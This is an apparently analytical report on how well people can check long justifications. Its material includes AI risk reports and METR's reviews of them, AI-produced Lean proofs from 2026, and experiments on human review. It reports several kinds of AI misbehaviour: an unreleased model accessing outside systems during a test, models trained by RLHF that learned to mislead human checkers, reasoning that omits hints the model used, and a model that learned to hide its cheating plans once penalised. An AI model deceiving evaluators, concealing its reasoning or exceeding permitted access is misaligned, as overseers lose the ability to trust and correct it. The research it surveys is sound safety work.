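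Another dispute concerned a survey. Anthropic reported that none of 16 employees thought the model could replace a junior researcher within three months, even with better tools. METR pointed out that five had first said it was likely or already possible, and changed their answers only after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

METR could see the full report, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and asked more than two dozen questions. Some answers reassured METR, but one revealed problems with an experiment's method. METR then suspected that other experiments had undiscovered problems. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but didn't, though METR reworded one minor point about the model's training to reveal less.

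METR agreed overall that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. The same kind of evidence misled people about the Nimrod, whose record covered 30 years rather than a few weeks.

METR was more critical of a separate Anthropic report, also from February, on whether Anthropic's models could automate research. METR (2026) accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low because of its own tests and other evidence that appeared after the model's release. It would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. A reader who knows only that METR agreed with the conclusion could easily think that it found Anthropic's argument convincing.

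Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 has 186 pages. At 400 words a page, it has about as much text as a 150-page impact statement. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the changes. A trust that helps govern the company can request an outside review, but thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for this report.

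OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. eWeek reports in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) that an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during a test, and that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one type while it strengthened its safeguards. The UK AISI has sketched a safety case that would rely on debate between AI systems.

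Outside experts can also write their own assessment instead of reviewing the developer's. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. An outside team is less likely to miss a danger that the developer left off its list, but it still depends on the companies for much of its information.

### Do long documents hide weak arguments?

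Haddon-Cave's complaint about length is partly right. A reader with 200 pages of hazards may stop asking which ones matter, and a thick report can look thorough to someone who hasn't opened it. Lord Cullen, who led an inquiry into a 1999 rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, made a related point. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes him as saying that safety cases were meant to be "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves".

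People often reply that a clear structure lets independent experts challenge a long argument one claim at a time. METR's work supports this. Its reviewers needed two weeks to find the weak claims, and they found the same doubt about testing in several places because Anthropic had stated what each claim relied on. The Nimrod safety case also listed its hazards one by one, but its independent adviser didn't read the reports. A shorter safety case that still called the fire improbable would not have made the aircraft safer.

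Independent readers are therefore probably more important than page limits, but they can't find everything. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap when it published its February report, so a reviewer could have read every page of that report without learning about it. Someone would have had to check the filters directly to find it.

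## Mathematical proofs produced by AI in 2026

The theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 are a good test of whether conclusions that a machine reaches first have arguments short enough for people to check, because a formal proof contains everything a checker needs. Reviewers of a safety case, by contrast, can read every page and still miss a fact about the world that isn't in it.

### Seventeen million lines

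The best-documented case is the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number *s* (a number with a real and an imaginary part) and returns another. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that at every other zero, the real part of *s* is exactly 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

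On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's Claude model. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no paper. It also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, close relatives of the zeta function. Alpöge said that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around the proof, and that a written version would be unreadable. He later put its length at about 60,000 pages, which would take 30 working years to read at a page an hour. Some news reports repeated a much higher figure that he had meant as a joke.

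Programs checked the proof the same day. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) logged each check as it finished. Every file had compiled by 16:43 UTC. At 19:05 an independently written checker called nanoda accepted the whole proof, after running for 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another, con-leche, took just over three minutes. Both checked an exported copy of about 62 gigabytes, which would take a person roughly 80 years to read at 240 words a minute without a break. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture did not get a check of this kind for 16 years.

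### What people still had to check

Lean can't judge whether a formal statement is the right one, so people had to. Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post with four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one written by AI:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem in ordinary mathematics?
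2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not another that looks like it?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the checker?

Buzzard illustrates the first question with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is 3 or more. A careless Lean version makes the claim for all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. That version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will still compile the statement, though it won't accept any proof of it.

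Answering the second question can also take some effort. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His own computer ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only after Anthropic lent him a 96-core machine.

The Riemann hypothesis takes two lines to state in Lean. The statement is that if *s* is a zero of the zeta function and is neither a negative even number nor 1, then its real part is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must return a value for every input, so the statement excludes that point. The wording comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library of checked mathematics, where experts had already reviewed it.

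Even a two-line theorem statement can depend on a lot of other text. Sutherland exported the statements of Alpöge's five main theorems without their proofs, and con-leche counted 51,692 definitions and results in the export. A statement is therefore short only for a reader who trusts Mathlib's definitions of complex numbers and the zeta function.

The statements about Dirichlet *L*-functions were new, so nobody had checked them. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* works through them clause by clause. In two of them, a strict inequality excludes the zeros whose real part is 0. Both statements would have been false if Alpöge had written "at least 0" instead of "more than 0".

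That kind of slip usually comes to light, because nobody can prove a false statement. A slip that makes the statement weaker is more dangerous, since the weaker version may be true and easy to prove. Buzzard touches on this in his post when he discusses Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's code proved it. The proof is good evidence that the theorem's list of groups leaves none out, because an incomplete list would make the theorem false, but it is weaker evidence that the definitions don't let in something extra.

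For the Riemann hypothesis, people could answer yes to all four questions within a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people had compiled the code by 21 November. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved Mathlib's statement, and several checkers in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided set theory is sound. Those formal proofs are reassuring because Lean's developers had found a bug in Lean's own checker earlier in the year.

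Some mathematicians still hesitate to say they know such a result is true. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman calls believing a theorem because Lean has verified it "basically an appeal to authority", and says he doesn't know OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them himself. He has a point, since few people have read the checkers' code. But relying on a checker differs from taking an ordinary authority's word, because anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory can rerun con-leche on the Riemann proof in a few minutes.

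### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge expected other people to simplify the proof massively, perhaps immediately. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the new version proves exactly the same five statements. Six checkers had accepted the compact edition by the next day.

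The first proof was therefore more than 220 times as long as it had to be. On 20 November, an observer could reasonably have concluded that the Riemann hypothesis had no proof short enough for a person to check, but five days later that conclusion looked much weaker. Nobody knows how much shorter the proof can get, because the lower bounds that logicians have proved apply to artificial families of statements and aren't useful for a single theorem like this one.

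Alpöge's figures allow a rough guess at how long the shorter version would be in prose. If 17 million lines correspond to 60,000 pages, each page covers about 280 lines. (At 35 lines of code to a page, the formal proof is about eight times as long as the written one, which is within the usual range for the de Bruijn factor.) At the same rate, Sernau's editions would come to about 270 and 1,060 pages. A mathematician who got through a page an hour could finish the shorter one in seven weeks and the longer one in about six months. The estimate for the shorter one is probably too low, because compact code fits more into each line.

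An earlier result about the same zeros also turned out to have a more familiar proof. In August 2026 Alpöge and a colleague, Furman, used Claude to prove that slightly more than two thirds of the zeros have real part 1/2. The previous record was slightly more than 5/12. In November, *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line* (Ye, 2026) proved the same bound with methods from papers about 25 years old. Ye asks whether someone could have combined those methods 26 years before Claude. If so, people could have found a human-sized argument for the result long before, but they looked for one only after an AI system had shown that the result was true.

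### Explaining the proof to people

The outline of the Riemann proof is already fairly easy to follow. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the proof into 14 components and three main steps:

1. The hard step concerns certain running totals over the prime numbers. It shows that for arbitrarily large *Y*, a combination of these totals stays below a limit only slightly larger than √*x* at every *x* between *Y* and *Y*^1.5.
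2. If the zeta function had a zero with real part greater than 1/2, the totals could not all stay below that limit. So there is no such zero.
3. Apart from −2, −4 and so on, the zeros come in pairs, placed symmetrically on either side of the line where the real part is 1/2. Since there are none to the right of the line, there are none to the left.

The second and third steps use well-understood methods. The first needs chains of about √*x* theta lifts, each of which turns one highly symmetric function into another, and draws on several other areas of modern number theory.

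Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, posted a 164-page guide to the proof the day after Alpöge's release, and a day later it had 265 pages. He wrote it with three AI systems and aimed for the style of classical number theory. The guide reduces the hard estimate to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz 2026), posted on 2 December, builds on the work of Alpöge, Sernau and Rubinstein. Holtz gives a short derivation of the Riemann hypothesis from an average of a sum over primes, but says that one arithmetic bound it needs is "not derived here".

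Both accounts explain how the hypothesis follows from the estimate but leave out much of the arithmetic behind the estimate. Readers who trust Lean for that arithmetic can check most of the rest themselves. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested a similar division of labour for debate.

The difficulty is finding an argument that a person can hold in mind, and turning the code into prose doesn't solve that. *The Riemann Handbook*, by the GitHub user tamnd, presents a Lean proof of the hypothesis as ordinary mathematics, and Alpöge already had a written version that he chose not to publish.

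The Riemann proof is also harder to check because it draws on many fields of mathematics. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* used a program to sort the steps of five formal proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof's steps were spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, the most of the five, and 29 per cent of its links joined steps in different fields. These numbers are rough, because Zador isn't a mathematician and the program sorted files partly by their names. But they suggest that even a specialist would know only part of the background, so the expanded length is greater for any single reader. Several specialists could divide the work, though each would have to rely on the others.

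According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected distilling the ideas to take years. People made faster progress in the first two weeks than that suggests, but they have explained the hardest part least.

Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. Hales (2026) writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that he values mathematics for its consistency and reliability, and a formal proof provides both. According to Zador, many others call proofs like Alpöge's sterile because they settle a question without giving anyone new understanding. A number theorist who hopes to use the method on another problem has reason to agree.

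### When the written proof and the formal proof differ

Many AI-generated results come with both a paper and a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the Lean proof may not show that the written proof is correct. When an AI system translates a written proof into Lean, the translation usually counts as a success once Lean accepts it. If the written proof contains a mistake, the AI system may repair it or find a different argument, and a reader who sees only that Lean accepted the result won't know this happened.

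They demonstrate this with a school-level example. The expression *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a false proof of this, which factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked it to write the argument in Lean. At *x* = 0 the factored form gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. ChatGPT instead found the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a valid Lean proof, but the proof it was given is still wrong.

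Their main example is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up, meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite in a finite time. One lemma in the paper limits the size of a function and its first *m* derivatives, using information about *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The corresponding Lean result needs information about *m* + 5 derivatives, so it is weaker. For a pressure term, the Lean code proves a different bound from the paper's, by a different argument.

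Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. The mismatch is harmless for someone who only wants to know whether solutions can blow up, but a mathematician who uses the paper's lemma elsewhere with only *m* + 4 derivatives would be relying on a version that Lean has not checked.

They also prove that no computer program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. This is another worst-case result, so people and AI systems may still translate most ordinary papers well enough. In the Navier–Stokes case, ChatGPT found the discrepancy over derivatives in under four minutes once someone asked it to compare the two versions of the lemma.

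Lean's acceptance of a proof's code doesn't show that every lemma in a paper about the proof is correct. Alpöge's release avoided this problem because it had no paper, but the problem arises as people write explanations of the proof.

### OpenAI's October papers

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems across most of mathematics. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI counted 63 per cent of the problems as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems and spent an average of three hours on each result.

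Page counts for the papers in the release can also leave out much of what a checker needs to know. One paper proves in 199 pages that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, which Alpöge's proof superseded six weeks later. Its formal statement takes nine lines. Another proves in 62 pages that no algorithm can always tell whether an equation has a solution in fractions, but it depends on two other new papers from the same release, which a checker would also have to read.

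Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, which sometimes provide a short, checkable proof that a claim is false. Most of the others were general proofs, which a reader has to follow step by step or have a program check.

About 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean proof, according to Leech and colleagues. Other counts range from a third to 45 per cent, partly because some include incomplete code. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. A sign error caused the withdrawals, and none of the three papers had Lean code. Leech and colleagues consider this amount of repair normal for new mathematics. The early count is probably a poor guide to the final error rate, since hardly anyone could have read most of the papers in four days.

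Lean code didn't guarantee that a program had checked the main result either. Buzzard's post on Xena counts around 38 papers, out of 290 with Lean code, in which the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who only noticed that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

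The writing made the papers harder for people to check. A commentator quoted in a Mastodon post by theHigherGeometer (2026) found most of them hard to read, even for experts, but also mentioned a colleague who asked Claude for a better-written version of one paper and got it. Some of the difficulty may therefore come from how the papers were first written rather than from the mathematics.

### How long human understanding takes

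AI-generated proofs vary a good deal in how quickly people can absorb them. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three results from the same day by how well "digested" they were. The first concerns the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction. The second concerns the Navier–Stokes equations when no outside force pushes the fluid. This table adds two other results from the autumn, and all five have computer-checked proofs:

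| Result | Released | Human reading |
|---|---|---|
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | early November | Experts have read and understood the proof |
| Existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory | 26 October | Five outside experts have accepted the proof |
| Euler blow-up | 20 November | The proof has a readable paper |
| Unforced Navier–Stokes blow-up | 20 November | The strategy is clear, but the paper needs rewriting |
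| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | People have explained parts of the proof |

Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed their conjecture in 2009. It implies that for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't find the answer with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof in early November, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. The company's AI system had found it on the third day of a run, The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports. Aaronson wrote the same month that experts had gone through the proof and understood it. So an AI system can settle a question open for 17 years with an argument that experts can understand within weeks.

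The Yang–Mills result shows that a theory of the particles that carry the strong nuclear force is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI released the proof on 26 October, and a committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) also complained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work that the proof relies on. A program that checks the logic would not detect this. The earlier work may have shortened the review, since specialists would already have known some of the ideas.

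Readable proofs written by people can take much longer to settle. Harald Helfgott announced a proof in 2013 that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. After corrections, it grew to more than 500 pages. Quanta Magazine reports that a formal version of the proof did not pass its checks until 10 November 2026.

On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a different proposed proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. Torres recounts that it was 940 pages long and that another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Mathematicians could therefore accept an unread proof of 17 million lines sooner than they could settle the status of a 940-page proof written for human readers.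 The AI models also found possible mistakes much faster than a specialist reading alone, although someone still had to judge their reports.

### Machine-checked software

Formal proofs can also show that software has certain properties. A proof can cover every input to a program, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tried. A proof can therefore establish that no input will make the program crash, which is the kind of negative claim that often lacks a short certificate.

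Proving properties of software used to take a great deal of work. In 2009, researchers verified seL4, the core of an operating system, which has about 8,700 lines of C code. They wrote around 200,000 lines of proof, and the work took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with a partner, Theorem, and in some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found.

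The two achievements aren't directly comparable, because the seL4 researchers proved much more about their program. They showed that the code does what a detailed specification requires. For one of Anthropic's libraries, which supports a type of computer chip called RISC-V, the proofs show only that single-threaded test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Those programs could still give wrong answers.

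A user still has to decide whether these proofs rule out the failures she is worried about. This is Buzzard's first question, and it is often harder to answer for software than for mathematics. Mathematicians have had 167 years to agree on what the Riemann hypothesis says, but most programs have no complete written statement of what they are supposed to do.

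## Experiments on how well people check what they read

Most justifications have no formal version, so a person has to find any mistakes in them. To measure how many mistakes readers find, researchers need documents with known mistakes. The simplest way to make one is to add mistakes to a good document.

### Errors planted in medical papers

In 1998 Godlee and colleagues took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who sent back reports commented on an average of two weaknesses. Neither removing the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports helped them find more. One group didn't know about the experiment and performed much like the others, so knowing about it probably doesn't explain why reviewers found so few weaknesses.

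A later trial at the *BMJ* tested whether training helps. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, describe how 607 reviewers received three papers several months apart, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. On the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors. Some of them then attended a one-day workshop, and others received a package to study at home. Both groups did better on the second paper than reviewers without training, as Schroter, Black and colleagues reported in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004). These are the average numbers of major errors they found:

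| Paper | No training | Workshop | Home study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, two to three months after training | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Third, about six months later | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |

In the *BMJ* trial, the differences in scores on the third paper were small enough to be due to chance once the researchers adjusted for scores on the first. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023) reports that trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7. These figures come from a single trial and match those for the *BMJ* trial's third paper, so they are probably the same result.

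Most reviewers still reached the right verdict. On the second paper, 76 per cent of those without training and 92 per cent of those who had studied at home recommended rejection. A reviewer needs to find only one fatal error to reject a paper, and some may have stopped looking once they found one. However, all three papers deserved rejection, so we can't tell from the trial how often these reviewers would have rejected a sound one.

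Adding reviewers should help, but nine reviewers would probably find the same few errors many times and still miss others, because some errors are easier to spot. More than 60 per cent of the reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed a fault in how the trial assigned people to groups, while reviewers were especially likely to miss errors concerning the context of the study. If all the errors were equally easy to spot and reviewers worked independently, nine reviewers who each found about 29 per cent of the errors (2.58 of nine) would together find about 95 per cent.

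### Mathematicians and students reading short proofs

Mathematicians do much better than this when a short proof contains a clear mistake. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012), 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year students judged six short proofs, three of which had clear mistakes. One was meant to show that *n* is a multiple of 3 whenever *n*² is, but it began by letting *n* = 3*m*, which assumes the conclusion. All 12 mathematicians rejected all three flawed proofs. The students accepted them about half the time, as they would have by guessing.

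The mathematicians took roughly 13 minutes over all six proofs and the students 11, a difference small enough to be chance, so hurrying doesn't explain why the students failed. But the students spent 55 per cent of their reading time on formulas, compared with 45 per cent for the mathematicians. The mathematicians also looked back and forth more often between neighbouring lines, presumably to see whether one followed from the other.

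The mathematicians disagreed about the other three proofs, which 7, 5 and 6 of the 12 accepted. One of these proofs goes from *n*² = 3*x* to *n* × *n* = 3*x*, and then to 3 dividing *n*. The conclusion is true, but the proof leaves out the theorem that a prime which divides a product must divide one of the numbers being multiplied. Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, showed the same proof to eight mathematicians. All eight noticed that this theorem would fill the gap. Five rejected the proof, with reservations, and Weber thinks they hesitated because nobody had told them whether a student at that stage could take the theorem for granted.

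So they agreed about the mathematics but not about how much a proof may leave out. Easwaran's account would predict this, since the steps an author can skip depend on the audience. Such disagreements can persist. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 mathematicians to judge one argument in undergraduate calculus. Applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians. Mathematicians who accepted it usually didn't change their minds after reading another mathematician's reason for rejecting it.

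The researchers often chose borderline cases, so their results don't show that mathematicians disagree about proofs in general. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, gave 94 mathematicians five arguments to judge. The mathematicians largely agreed about the ordinary proofs. They disagreed about one argument that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but they regarded both as unusual and knew that colleagues might judge them differently.

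Weber also recorded what the eight mathematicians did at each step. They judged 225 steps in all and accepted 122 at once. They rejected 20 and couldn't decide about six. In the other 77 cases, they were unsure at first but convinced themselves to accept the step. They used a proof of their own in 15 of these cases and a less formal argument in 33.

In 19 cases the mathematicians relied only on examples. One wanted to know whether a perfect square can leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. After squaring 5, 6, 7, 8 and 24 and getting only remainders of 0 and 1, the mathematician accepted that it can't. This is correct, but five examples don't prove it. Four of the eight mathematicians also couldn't decide whether one step was justified in a correct proof published in a journal. None of them specialised in number theory, the subject of the proofs.

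People may not know how they check what they read. Weber's mathematicians said they read a proof for the general idea before going back to the details. Eye-tracking data showed little sign of this. On average, the mathematicians in the 2012 study had used half their reading time before they first looked at a proof's last line. Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, found no evidence that mathematicians skim research papers either.

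### The cost of checking an AI's answer

Checking is worth the effort only if it's easier than doing the task again. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, but only one was connected to the start. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants saw only its answer, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

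The researchers measured *overreliance*, how often people accept the AI's answer when it is wrong. When people saw no route, they accepted more wrong answers as the mazes got harder. Showing the route made no clear difference on mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. On 50 by 50 mazes it reduced overreliance, because following a route is much easier than solving a maze of that size.

In further experiments, some people received the route as written directions such as "left, up, right", which take more effort to follow than a highlighted line showing the same route. Overreliance fell more when the explanation was easier to follow. It also fell when the researchers offered more money for correct answers. Two justifications with the same content can therefore take different amounts of time to check, and how much people check depends partly on what they gain from it.

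Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an AI system's explanation helps people when it lets them check the system's answer. They think this explains confusing results from other experiments. Researchers had hoped that a person who saw the explanation would do better than either the person or the system alone. Fok and Weld listed 29 tasks from published studies. In five of them, such as mazes and trivia questions, the explanation let people check the answer, and in each, people who saw it did better than either alone. That happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three, people did as well when they saw only the system's answer and its stated confidence.

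Many of the unhelpful explanations showed which facts had influenced the system most. A reader who learns that a program gave a lot of weight to a defendant's age still can't tell from that whether the defendant will commit another crime. The highlighted chest X-rays described earlier had the same weakness.

The split of five out of five against none out of 21 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results had appeared. Their theory could have influenced how they sorted the studies. The maze experiments are better evidence, because the researchers chose in advance how much effort checking would take and varied it.

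Even in a maze, the explanation settles whether there is a way out only when the AI's route reaches the exit. A route that goes through a wall shows that the AI made a mistake, but there may still be another way out.

### Longer explanations and confidence

When people can't check an explanation, they may judge it by its length. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people answers from language models and asked how likely each was to be correct. People generally overestimated the answers' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the extra text didn't make the answers more accurate or help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

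Forecasters made a similar mistake when they gave higher ratings to longer rationales. Length might still be a reasonable clue to quality when people do the writing, since better forecasters wrote more on average. It's a poor clue with a language model, which can produce 500 words as easily as 50.

Steyvers and colleagues also found that people's estimates became more accurate when explanations were reworded to match how confident the model was. This makes the source easier to judge, though it doesn't help anyone check an argument. People sometimes judge human experts by their tone, and UK AISI lists as an open question whether AI models give similar signals in fields where the listener isn't an expert.

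### Training models to be checkable or convincing

Developers can train a model to write arguments that people find easier to check. The best-known attempt is *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), by Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI, who used school mathematics problems. They trained a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then trained a larger model in two roles, a helpful one that earned a reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions and a sneaky one that earned it for doing so with incorrect solutions. They repeated the process, so the verifier learned from the tricks that had fooled it.

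People with limited time then checked the solutions. As training went on, they became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky ones. When the researchers rewarded a model only for correct answers, its solutions became harder to follow, and people made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them. But that model solved more problems than the helpful one.

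In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward that depended only on whether people would judge an answer correct. They then gave people three to ten minutes to check each answer. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent on questions about long passages, and from 30 to 48 per cent on programming problems.

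Although nobody had told the models to deceive anyone, they had learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers, and to write programs that passed people's simple tests but failed on other inputs.

An increase like this makes a person's approval much weaker evidence that an answer is right. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and people accept 90 per cent of those. If they also accept 41 per cent of the wrong answers, 69 per cent of the answers they accept are right. If they accept 65 per cent of the wrong answers, only 58 per cent are right, not much better than the 50 per cent they would get by accepting everything.

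The two studies are compatible. Kirchner and colleagues knew the right answers and used them in training, so a convincing mistake never earned the helpful model a reward. Developers can't do this on questions whose answers nobody knows, which are the questions where they most need people to check the argument. Giving people more time might also have prevented some of the mistakes that Wen and colleagues saw. But slower checkers produce fewer ratings to train on, and UK AISI considers it unresolved whether the tradeoff is worthwhile.

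Both studies used models that are now far out of date, but some later work has looked at the kinds of output people have to check today. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck et al., 2025) contains more than 5,000 AI-written proofs of competition problems, marked by people with competition experience. When two people independently marked the same proof, they agreed about 90 per cent of the time. That is fairly good, but such problems are short and have well-established marking standards.

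AI systems can help people check code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI asked contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written. A model trained to criticise code found more of these bugs than paid human reviewers did. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone.

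Other researchers have replaced the person with an AI model. Zhang and colleagues had one model question another about difficult science and general knowledge problems. The answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. The questioner rejected most answers when the other model had instructions to defend something false. These simulations are cheap to run, but they provide no evidence about how often people make mistakes.

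### Whether the stated reasoning produced the answer

A model's explanation can mislead readers about how the model reached its answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models a series of example questions in which the correct option was always labelled A, followed by a new question. This made the models choose A more often, but their explanations gave other reasons for the choice and almost never mentioned the pattern. In another version, the prompt had no example questions but suggested a wrong answer, and one model's accuracy on a set of tasks fell by 36 percentage points.

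Newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, but these can leave things out too. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent.

Those hints were simple enough for a model to use without writing anything down. Later in 2025, METR repeated the experiment with hints that a model could use only by working through several steps, and the written reasoning nearly always revealed them. So the reasoning may be most informative on hard problems, where the model needs it. But training can make the reasoning less informative. When OpenAI researchers penalised a model in 2025 for writing down its plans to cheat, it learned to cheat without mentioning them.

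Whether an explanation is faithful to how the model chose its answer matters less when the argument is complete. Suppose a model chooses A because of the pattern in the examples, and then writes a correct proof that A is right. The proof doesn't describe how the model chose A, but readers can still check it. Fok and Weld call faithfulness largely irrelevant to judging a single answer, though they accept that it may help people who want to debug a system or predict how it will behave elsewhere.

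Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs a conference timetable along with the claim that it has no clashes. The organiser can check this against the records of speakers and rooms, regardless of how the model produced the timetable. This works because the timetable lists every talk, so any clash must appear in it.

Suppose a model recommends one of 200 job applicants and gives three reasons. All three might be true even if the model chose her because of the university she attended. A reader could confirm each reason and still not know whether there were better reasons to choose another applicant. To accept the recommendation, the reader has to trust that the model compared the applicants sensibly, and the stated reasons are evidence of that only if they describe how it chose. Most medical notes, court opinions and forecasters' rationales are incomplete in the same way,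 so Fok and Weld's conclusion applies to far fewer documents than one might think.

### Short experiments and long checks

One objection is that these experiments are too short. Participants in the maze studies spent about 20 minutes on the whole task, while Hales's referees worked on his proof for around four years. An expert with weeks can look up sources, redo calculations and ask colleagues, so she should find more mistakes.

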